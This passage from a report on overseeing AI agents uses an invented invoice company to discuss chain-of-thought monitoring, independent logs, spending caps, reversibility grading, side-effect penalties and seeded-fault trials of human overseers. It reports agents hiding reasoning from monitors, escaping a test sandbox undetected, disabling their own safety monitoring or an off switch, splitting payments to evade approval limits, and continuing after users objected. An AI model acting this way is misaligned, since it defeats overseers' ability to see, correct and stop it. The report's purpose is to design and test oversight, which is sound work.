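A specification should therefore require things the overseer can check, such as sources, assumptions and contradictions, before it requires an explanation. Before adding an explanation, the company should test it on both correct and incorrect orders. If it makes the overseer approve more of both, it has made her less useful.

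### The agent's account of its own reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. It is better for an overseer to treat this text as one fallible source among several than as a record of why the agent acted. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways it can fail: the text may not reflect what produced the action, it may be illegible or in a kind of code, or the model may have done much of its reasoning without writing it down.

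The overseer may not see the text in full either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give users only summaries of it. Even when the text is available, people don't always read it. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped it or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention.

Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Ifeng, recent models can solve harder problems without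 writing out the steps and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. AISI tested those omissions only under explicit instructions, so the results don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its two measures imperfect proxies.

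An agent's visible reasoning is still worth monitoring because it can reveal a problem that no other record would. If the invoice agent writes that it is splitting a payment to stay under the approval limit, the overseer should stop the payment at once. She learns much less when the agent writes nothing suspicious, so a requirement can treat visible reasoning as grounds for stopping a payment but not for approving one.

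### Records the agent cannot write

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a result verifiable if evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can confirm it. The invoice company has several sources, and they differ in how far the agent can influence them:

| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | What the agent reports | It may be wrong or incomplete |
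| A log the agent can edit | Little more than the message | The agent can change or delete entries |
| A log kept by the payment system | Every order the agent sent, with account, amount and time | It leaves out the reasons and anything the agent did elsewhere |
| The bank's record | Where the money went | It may arrive too late to cancel |
| A phone call to the supplier | Whether the account is really theirs | The phone number may come from the forged email |

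Hossain and colleagues built their approval screen on this kind of independent log, in which a separate recorder captures what the agent did. The software also tracks which files the agent made from which others. It flagged 107 of 120 prepared violations, including 69 of the 80 that built up over several steps. Of those 80, it flagged only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and 51 when parts of the log were missing. An accurate but incomplete log can therefore leave the overseer badly informed. When evidence is missing, the software reports "unknown" instead of "allowed", which is worth requiring of any approval screen.

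A tester can check the invoice company's log in an afternoon. The tester logs in as the agent and tries to alter an old entry, which should be impossible. The tester then turns off recording for a minute to see whether the screen marks the gap, and plants a mismatch between the agent's report and the payment log to see whether anything flags it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs in routine audits too.

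Logs of actions also have limits. AISI also tested a monitor that saw only what models did, not what they wrote. According to Ifeng, recent models broke out of a weakly protected simulated test environment undetected by this monitor more often than earlier models did. Likewise, the payment system's log could show an order that matches its invoice even though the invoice is forged, so the company still needs to confirm a changed account number by phone.

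## Setting limits on scope and on irreversible actions

A scope limit is a fixed bound on what an agent may do unattended, such as how long it may run or how much it may spend. Unlike enough time and good information, which help an overseer only if she is paying attention, it works even when she isn't.

The later history of Anthropic's vending machine shows why a spending limit is useful. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude did much better in a second round at Anthropic's offices, with improved models and another AI agent acting as "CEO". The improvement did not carry over to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses stayed trivial, presumably because a small shop has little to lose, and a spending limit deliberately provides the same protection.

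### Five limits and their counterparts in weapons

The Geneva drafts bounded an autonomous weapon by time, area and number of engagements. An agent needs similar limits, plus one on value and one on the other agents it may create. For the invented invoice company, they could be:

| Limit | Nearest weapons limit | For the invoice agents | How a tester can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Operating time | An agent stops after two hours unless the overseer renews its run | Leave it alone for two hours and one minute |
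| Number of actions | Number of engagements | 120 orders per run | Give it 121 invoices |
| Value | None | €50,000 a day from the company's account | Submit an order that takes the total one euro over |
| Systems reached | Area | The invoice inbox, purchasing records and payment system | Use the agent's login to try to open the payroll system |
| Sub-agents | None | They share the limits of the agent that created them | Have the agent delegate half its invoices and see whether the total still stops at the cap |

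The first two limits coincide only because each agent sends one order a minute. If an update made the agents ten times faster, each could send 1,200 orders in two hours, so the company also needs the limit on the number of orders.

The comparison between AI agents and weapons is weakest for limits on area. A drone with fuel for 100 kilometres can't hit a city 1,000 kilometres away, whatever its software does. Software agents have no such physical limit, since an agent that can send email can reach anyone with an address. The closest substitute is a list of permitted systems, but those systems can pass data to systems outside the list. Suppose the agent may write to a shared spreadsheet but may not open the payroll system. If the payroll system reads that spreadsheet every night, the agent can change people's wages without leaving its permitted systems. A tester therefore has to find out which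 other programs use the agent's output. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar difficulty in the EU's AI Act, which rests on the unstated assumption that an AI system has meaningful bounds when a company deploys it.

A software agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times at almost no cost, whereas a weapon runs out of ammunition. Several agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Sub-agents add to the risk because they can multiply quickly. If every agent may create three others, one agent becomes 121 after four generations. If each has its own daily spending cap of €50,000, together they could spend just over €6 million in a day. The cap therefore has to apply to the account they all draw on.

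### How a cap bounds the loss

Suppose one of the company's agents starts paying the wrong accounts, and nobody notices for two hours. It sends 60 orders an hour, so there are 120 wrong orders. The bank cancels orders only within 10 minutes, so the overseer can still stop the last 10. At €2,000 each, the others cost

(120 − 10) × €2,000 = €220,000

Now suppose the payment system rejects any order that would take the day's total above €50,000. It accepts 25 of the wrong orders and rejects the rest. All 25 are final by the time the overseer notices, but the company cannot lose more than €50,000 that day even if she never notices. If all five agents had the same fault, the cap would still limit the loss to €50,000 instead of €1.1 million.

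The cap bounds the loss per day, not per fault:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the fault

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. A payment fault that went undetected for that long could cost €2.7 million under the same cap, so the specification still needs a limit on detection time.

If the spending cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend €50,000 just before midnight and another €50,000 just after. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours avoids this. If two agents each submit a €2,000 order when only €2,000 is left, software that checks both orders before recording either will accept both. A tester should try this on purpose, because it may never happen in a test with one agent. A limit on the size of each payment is a useful addition, but an agent can get around it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

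### Grading actions by whether they can be undone

The cap treats all payments alike, although some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo within a stated time and cost. Both limits are necessary because a payment that the company could recover only after two years in court is not reversible in practice.

A company can grade an action by asking five questions:

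1. **Can anyone undo it?** Restoring the earlier state exactly is better than making up for the change, as a refund does.
2. **Who can?** It may be the agent, the overseer or an outsider who has to agree.
3. **How soon must they act?** The bank's limit is 10 minutes. A backup may last 30 days.
4. **What does it cost?** The cost includes any work that other people lose.
5. **Has anyone tested it?** If not, the other four answers are guesses.

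*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for the result and suggests a rule for each. The last column applies them to the invented invoice agent.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Read an invoice |
| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Put an unsent order on hold |
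| R2 | A known further step makes up for it at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Send an order that the company can still cancel |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay a known supplier twice |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | Email confidential prices to a competitor |

An action qualifies as R1 if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is to restore it already has the authority to do so without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

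An action's class can change over time. A payment order is in R2 for the 10 minutes in which it can be cancelled. After that it is in R3 if the money went to a known supplier, and probably in R4 if it went to a fraudster who has emptied the account. The company should use the class that applies when it usually discovers mistakes. If that is two hours after the payment, the 10-minute cancellation period shouldn't improve the class.

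An agent's task usually consists of several actions, and the sequence is only as reversible as its least reversible step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible) and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. Suppose the agent corrects an address (1.0), sends an order that the company can cancel for a small fee (0.9) and emails the supplier's bank details to a stranger (0). The sequence scores 0, even though its average of 0.63 might look tolerable. A person sets the weights behind these scores by hand for each tool, so two companies could score the same sequence differently.

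An action that is easy to reverse can still be unsafe. Anyone can switch a hospital alarm back on in a second, but a patient may die while it is off. Conversely, nobody can unsend a routine payment reminder, but this hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as separate from severity, and a specification should grade both.

It is less clear that two people would give an action the same grade. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use, and put 115 of the 203 that change anything in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 ratings he gave, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a co-author, so the result is weak evidence of how often independent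 graders would agree. Still, a company that wants a checkable grade should record the answers to the five questions as well as the class, so that a second grader can see which answers they disagree on.

Tools' own labels are not a good substitute. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's description can mark it as read-only or destructive, but there is no label for an action that someone can make up for later. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels of 481 tools into their classes, the results for 118 differed from their own draft classification.

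Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that better planning cannot remove the difficulty of undoing an action once the agent has taken it, because the difficulty comes from the tools. In their examples, the sender of a mistaken email can send a correction and a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee, but nobody can reverse a settled payment. They recommend changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or postponing the irreversible step. Holding each invoice order for an hour would postpone that step and keep the order in R1 for the hour.

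### Actions that only look reversible

An agent can delete a message it posted by mistake, but people may already have read it. A test that checks only whether the message is gone from the screen would wrongly count the deletion as a successful undo. Similarly, if an agent publishes a password for five minutes and then removes it, the company still has to replace the password.

Other undo commands fail for technical reasons. Waghmare and Sufi tried several in controlled tests:

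| Action | Way of undoing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Put back a saved copy | When a colleague had edited the file since, this erased the colleague's work in all eight tests |
| Save a version in Git, a program that tracks changes to code | The documented undo command | It normally worked, but during an unfinished merge of two versions it lost the record of the merge |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | When someone had added a row since, this erased the row |
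| Close a browser tab | Reopen the tab | Unsaved plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari; unsaved formatted text was lost in all three |

These were a few hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often undoing fails. The database case is the most instructive for a tester, because the deletion left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, and a before-and-after comparison would have passed. A tester therefore has to check both that the agent's mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. In the file tests, a method that merged the two sets of changes removed the mistake and kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

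Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent keeps a memory between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished task and an effect on the outside world. It finds that rollback is the rarest capability, especially for outside effects. Suppose a forged email leads the invoice agent to store a wrong account number. Correcting the number takes seconds, but it doesn't bring back the payments made in the meantime. To find them, the company needs a log of which stored facts each payment relied on, and it has to start keeping that log before anything goes wrong.

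The overseer's screen should show which steps can be undone and which can't. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo window that previews the steps the software can reverse and marks the ones it can't, to avoid "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". A tester can test such a window by setting up a task with one irreversible step and checking whether the window marks it.

### Penalising lost options with a formula

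Grading works only for actions that somebody thought to list, so alignment researchers have looked for a general formula to discourage an agent from doing lasting damage of any kind.

One candidate is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about by doing nothing:

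penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible states of the world, and *R* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The agent receives its reward for the task minus a multiple of this penalty. A robot will then walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its task reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

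To illustrate the calculation, suppose a payment order has three possible states: unsent, sent but cancellable, and final. A cancelled order counts as unsent. While the order is unsent, the agent can reach all three states. Once it is final, the agent can no longer reach the other two, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. But immediately after the agent sends the order, the penalty is zero, because the agent could still cancel. The harm is delayed, like that of a vase on a moving conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues account for such delayed effects by also comparing what would happen later if the agent did nothing more.

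How well a penalty for side effects works depends heavily on the baseline it uses. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent tries to prevent any lasting change, including changes that other people want. In one simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off the belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may earn its reward for rescuing a vase and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems in the tests, but this baseline can fail when doing nothing is harmful. If a car on a winding road would crash without the agent's steering, the penalty would ignore coffee that the car spills on the way, because the crash would have spilled it too.

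Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing)

*Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* afterwards, and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a short route that wedges a crate in a corner, and 0.9 for a longer route that pushes the crate aside. It has two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Wedging the crate lowers them to 2 and 3, while pushing it aside lowers only the second, to 5. With λ at 0.5, the short route scores 1 − 0.5 × 11/16, or 0.66, and the longer one scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 1/16, or 0.87, so the robot takes the longer route even though nobody told it that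 crates matter. The experiments used random extra goals, and five were enough.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch gains ability. In a simulated test, an agent using relative reachability, which penalises only losses, disabled the switch. An agent using attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, but only if it had a perfect model of its surroundings and could plan several steps ahead. A simpler version that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch.

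Most of these experiments used small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested an agent in a game with billions of possible states. On one task, the agent earned 98% of an ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. On another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

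Several things stand in the way of using either formula on an agent with real tools:

- Relative reachability in its exact form needs the distance between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond simple grids. Nobody can list the possible states of a company's email.
- The agent has to learn what its actions make possible. The game-playing agent took 100,000 random steps before it even began to learn its extra goal. No company would let an agent explore its bank account like that.
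- A correct payment closes off the same options as a wrong one. If the agent believes both are right, a penalty strong enough to prevent the wrong payment also prevents the correct one.
- The attainable utility penalty concerns the agent's own abilities, so the agent might avoid it by building a helper that has no such penalty.

Later work addresses some of this. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjust the caution setting as they go:

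new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, α is the harm rate that the company accepts, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 1%, 99 harmless actions cancel the extra caution from one harmful action. In tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the rate of harm stayed close to the target. The adjustment makes the penalty much more practical, but it controls a long-run rate and adjusts only after harm has occurred. The five invoice agents send 300 orders an hour, so a 1% target would allow three harmful payments an hour on average.

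To check whether an agent stayed within its task, a tester can make two copies of the company's systems, run the agent on one, and leave the other alone for the same time. Every difference between the copies should be part of the task. If the agent was supposed to pay 50 invoices and also deleted a folder, the tester would see that the folder was missing, even if nobody had thought to forbid deleting folders. The comparison covers only what happened inside the copies, so it would miss the effect of an email on the person who read it.

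### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

A spending cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

A specification should therefore say that neither the agent nor any agent it creates is able to change its limits, permissions, monitoring or the means of stopping it. The words "is able to" matter because an instruction not to make these changes relies on the agent's obedience. Unlike the Geneva clause on mission changes, this rule doesn't need the word "significantly", because an invoice agent has no good reason to make even small changes to its own cap.

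The tester logs in with the agent's credentials and tries each way around the rule:

- change the cap in the payment system
- edit the program that enforces it
- create a new login with wider permissions
- switch off an alert or shorten the log
- ask another agent with more access to do any of these

All of the attempts should fail and appear in a log that the agent can't edit. The tester should also give the agent a task that it can finish only by exceeding the cap. The agent should stop and report the problem.

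Nayebi gives the off switch its own place in his ranking of objectives for a mathematical reason. His version of attainable utility preservation averages the penalty over all the extra goals. If a working off switch were just one of 20 such goals, it would directly contribute at most a twentieth of the total penalty, and the agent might accept that for a large enough reward.

The agent may still persuade a person to raise the cap, for example by truthfully reporting that 40 suppliers are waiting to be paid. To guard against this, the company can require approval from two people, at least one of whom doesn't depend on the agent's output, and delay any increase until the next day.

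The rule is harder to apply to a coding agent whose job includes maintaining the monitoring software. The agent can propose a change, but a person should review it and put it into effect.

### What tight limits cost

The €50,000 cap could be expensive in the company's ordinary business. The five agents send 2,400 orders worth €4.8 million in an eight-hour day, so the cap would stop them after about five minutes. If people had to check the other 2,375 orders at three minutes each, the work would take 119 hours a day, or about 15 full-time staff. At an assumed €50,000 a year each, they would cost €750,000 a year. The cap saves €170,000 when one agent goes wrong for two hours, so it would pay for itself only if that happened at least five times a year.

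The company can do better by combining the cap with the grading. A known supplier who is overpaid will usually deduct the excess from the next invoice, while a fraudster won't. If 1% of orders go to accounts the company has never paid before, that is 24 orders a day, worth €48,000, so a €50,000 cap on those orders alone would rarely interfere. This cap would limit losses from forged account numbers, but not from a fault that pays known suppliers twice. Payments to known suppliers would need a separate, much higher cap.

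Experiments show that automatic limits can also make agents worse at completing tasks. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that blocks any action scoring below 0.80 for reversibility, using six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The gate improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but the model that performed best without the gate fell from 0.66 to 0.54 there, and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they are better evidence of the gate's drawbacks than of its benefits.

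Limits that require approval use up the overseer's attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, all by one older model. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions would have cut the number of requests to 1,087. But in a separate set of 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded, that version would have paused only nine of the harmful actions, while the full rules would have paused all 29, partly because they treated simply opening a web page as a possible data leak.

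Asking the overseer for permission more often can also make each request less effective, as it did for Anthropic's testers, so a limit that constantly triggers requests may weaken the supervision it was meant to support. Leaving the remaining orders until the next day avoids this, but the suppliers have to wait. Staff who run into either kind of limit every morning will probably press for a figure so high that it never applies.

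These costs are a good reason to revise limits over time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and well-judged human control. It calls this a heuristic and sets no thresholds, but the invoice company could set its own. For example, it might double the cap after a month in which staff found every wrong payment within a day and recovered the money in a practice run. The cap should return to its old level after an update to the AI model, because the evidence came from the previous version.

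## Testing whether overseers catch and stop errors

Scope limits cap the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but they don't show whether the overseer notices them. A company can test this with a seeded-fault trial, in which someone plants known errors in the agent's work and counts how many the overseer catches and stops. Anthropic ran a simple trial of this kind when it inserted a dangerous command into each of 1,053 testers' sessions.

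### Choosing and planting the faults

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that agents really make, and several collections now provide examples. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies real incidents. In one, an agent at the app-building service Lovable reversed a login check, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught this, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal incident log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a remote server. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides 986 recordings of agents at work, with notes on when each error began, when it became visible and whether the agent recovered by itself.

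For the invented invoice company, the tester could plant a second invoice for the same delivery, a forged change of bank account, an invoice for 100 chairs when only 80 arrived, and a report from the agent that cites a purchase order nobody placed.

The choice of planted faults can decide a test's result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% of the time in the hardest. A manager who wanted a good score could plant only easy faults, so someone who isn't responsible for the overseers' results should choose the mix of faults before the trial starts.

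The tester should plant the faults upstream of any software that decides what the overseer sees, because otherwise the trial won't reveal faults that the software hides from her. The faults also have to be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text of the approval prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester clicked "approve". The invoice company could put a hidden mark on planted orders so that the payment system doesn't send them to the bank.

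The test should use the people who normally oversee the agents, on ordinary shifts, with their usual number of agents. They should know that planted errors occur but not when. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. If the company wants to compare two screens using the same faults and the same people, it should leave a long gap between the two tests. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists waited six weeks before reading the same mammograms again with AI support.

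### Scoring the trial

Suppose the planted fault is a forged account number. One overseer notices it, holds the payment and restores the old number in the supplier file. A second notices it but only cancels this payment, so next month's will go to the forger. A third cancels the payment because the amount looks high and never notices the account number. All three stopped the payment, but only the first corrected the account number. The tester should therefore record whether the overseer detected the fault, whether she took the right action before the bank's deadline, and what reason she gave.

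The tester also needs to confirm that the agent stops when told to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 25 incidents in which a fairly closely supervised agent continued or even escalated after its user objected.

When the overseer gets something wrong, it helps to know whether she copied the agent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors in training, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The invoice company could use the same rule to distinguish mistakes copied from the agent from the overseers' own.

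An overseer's score must also include false stops, as with AI supervisors. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the most informative screen refused 17 of 120 safe requests. At that rate, an overseer who reviews 45 correct orders an hour would wrongly hold about six. False stops are easy to measure because correct orders are plentiful. If an overseer reviews 149 correct orders without a false stop, the tester can be 95% confident that her false-stop rate is below 2%.

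### How many faults to plant

Suppose the requirement is that overseers stop at least 90% of faults. An overseer who stops exactly 90% has a chance of 0.9^*n* of stopping all *n* planted faults. This is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29, so 29 faults with no miss are enough to show at 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. If the tester allows one miss, the chance becomes

0.9^*n* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

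which first falls below 5% at 46 faults. Fifteen faults without a miss, the FDA's minimum number of participants, would fall well short.

The smallest trial is hard on good overseers:

| Misses allowed | Faults needed | Chance of passing if she really stops 95% | Chance of passing if she really stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 99% |

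An overseer who stops 95% of faults meets the requirement but fails the 29-fault trial about three times in four. A company that expects its overseers to be only slightly better than the requirement should plant many more faults. It must also choose the row before the trial starts, because extending a 29-fault trial after each miss gives a weak overseer several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

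### Why repeated faults count for less

The calculation assumes that each fault is an independent draw from a large population of overseers and situations. That assumption fails when one person is tested on all twenty-nine faults, because whatever makes her miss the first may make her miss the next.

Suppose four out of five overseers stop 99% of faults and the remaining one stops only half. On average they stop about 89%, so the company should fail the test. If 29 different overseers receive one fault each, the chance that they stop all of them is about 4%. If the tester picks one overseer and gives her all 29 faults, the chance is about 60%, because she is probably one of those who stop 99%.

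Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective faults = total faults / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of faults per overseer and *ρ* measures how alike each overseer's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ten overseers receive ten faults each and *ρ* is 0.2, the 100 faults count as about 36 independent faults. If *ρ* is 1, they count as ten. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this similarity in their analysis, because treating their 960 decisions as independent would have made the results look too precise.

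A company with only four overseers can't test 29 people, but it can test each of the four on at least 29 faults of many types, spread over several weeks, and report each person's score. The results apply to those four and are weak evidence about whoever replaces them.

Repeated testing also changes how overseers perform. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. The feedback is useful as training, but the second score doesn't show how well an overseer would do without it.

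### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have found this effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

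Adding reviewers didn't solve this. At 10%, the majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than a single student did. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a rare case, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong.

A trial in which half the orders are wrong will therefore overstate the overseer's performance, but a realistic rate can make the trial very long. The invoice agents send 2,400 orders in an eight-hour day. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and the tester plants faults at the same rate, planting 29 takes 12 working days. At one in 10,000, it takes 121 working days, or about half a year. In that case the tester can plant faults more often than they occur, but should report the rate next to the score. Running part of the trial at a lower rate would show how quickly performance drops as faults become rarer.

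### How many orders one overseer can check

The invoice company's five agents send 300 orders an hour. If a routine check of the supplier, account and amount takes 45 seconds, the overseer can do

3,600 / 45 = 80 checks an hour

which covers 27% of the orders. Checking all of them would take 3.75 people who never paused. If the company tells one person to review everything, she has 12 seconds per order.

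If software sends her only the riskiest 15%, she reviews 45 orders an hour, which takes 2,025 seconds, or 56% of the hour. If one in ten of these orders needs another three minutes of investigation, she is busy for 79% of the hour, not counting email or breaks.

Sorting has another advantage. If the riskiest 15% contains 80% of the wrong orders, wrong orders are about five times as common among those she checks as in the whole stream, which should make her less likely to overlook them. But the sorting also puts a ceiling on the result:

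share of faults stopped = share sent for review × share she stops

If the software sends the reviewer 80% of the wrong orders and she stops 90% of those, the company stops 72% of all wrong orders (0.8 × 0.9). For the company to stop 90%, the software would have to send her at least 90% of them, even if she stopped every one she saw.

Checking random orders from the other 85% is a slow way to find out what the software misses. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, five random checks an hour would turn up a wrong order about once every 850 hours. Planting faults in the full stream gives an answer within weeks.

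### Automation bias and loss of skill in medicine

Researchers measured automation bias in doctors before they measured it in people who use agents. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to about 46%.

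*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a larger benefit from experience. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI system's markings. Where the system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the markings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readings, chance could partly explain why the very experienced readers' result didn't change.

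Doctors may also lose skill when AI does part of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

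The 95% interval for that drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* still describes as scarce the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skill. The result justifies testing for lost skill, but not assuming it. Every few months, the invoice company could have each overseer process a batch of invoices with some planted errors, without the agent, and compare her score with her previous one.

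### Trials with people who use agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The table compares the people who approved every action with the overseers in three other groups of trial participants.

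| Trial | People | Planted errors | Errors stopped | Correct actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39.4% | Not measured |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% | 5.9% |

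None of these groups came close to 90%. The lowest score comes from the trial in which faults were rarest, which is consistent with the blood cell experiments, but the tasks and the people also differed. Yan's planted errors were also debatable. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't asked for but many people would appreciate. A trial should use faults that the company's own experts agree are wrong.

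Planting errors is a better test of oversight than asking people how carefully they checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the defect. Time spent was a better sign, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading. Managers who use software that tracks typing to flag idle overseers could therefore punish careful ones.

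Skill in the task mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company recruiting overseers for the invoice agents should probably look for people who know invoices.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

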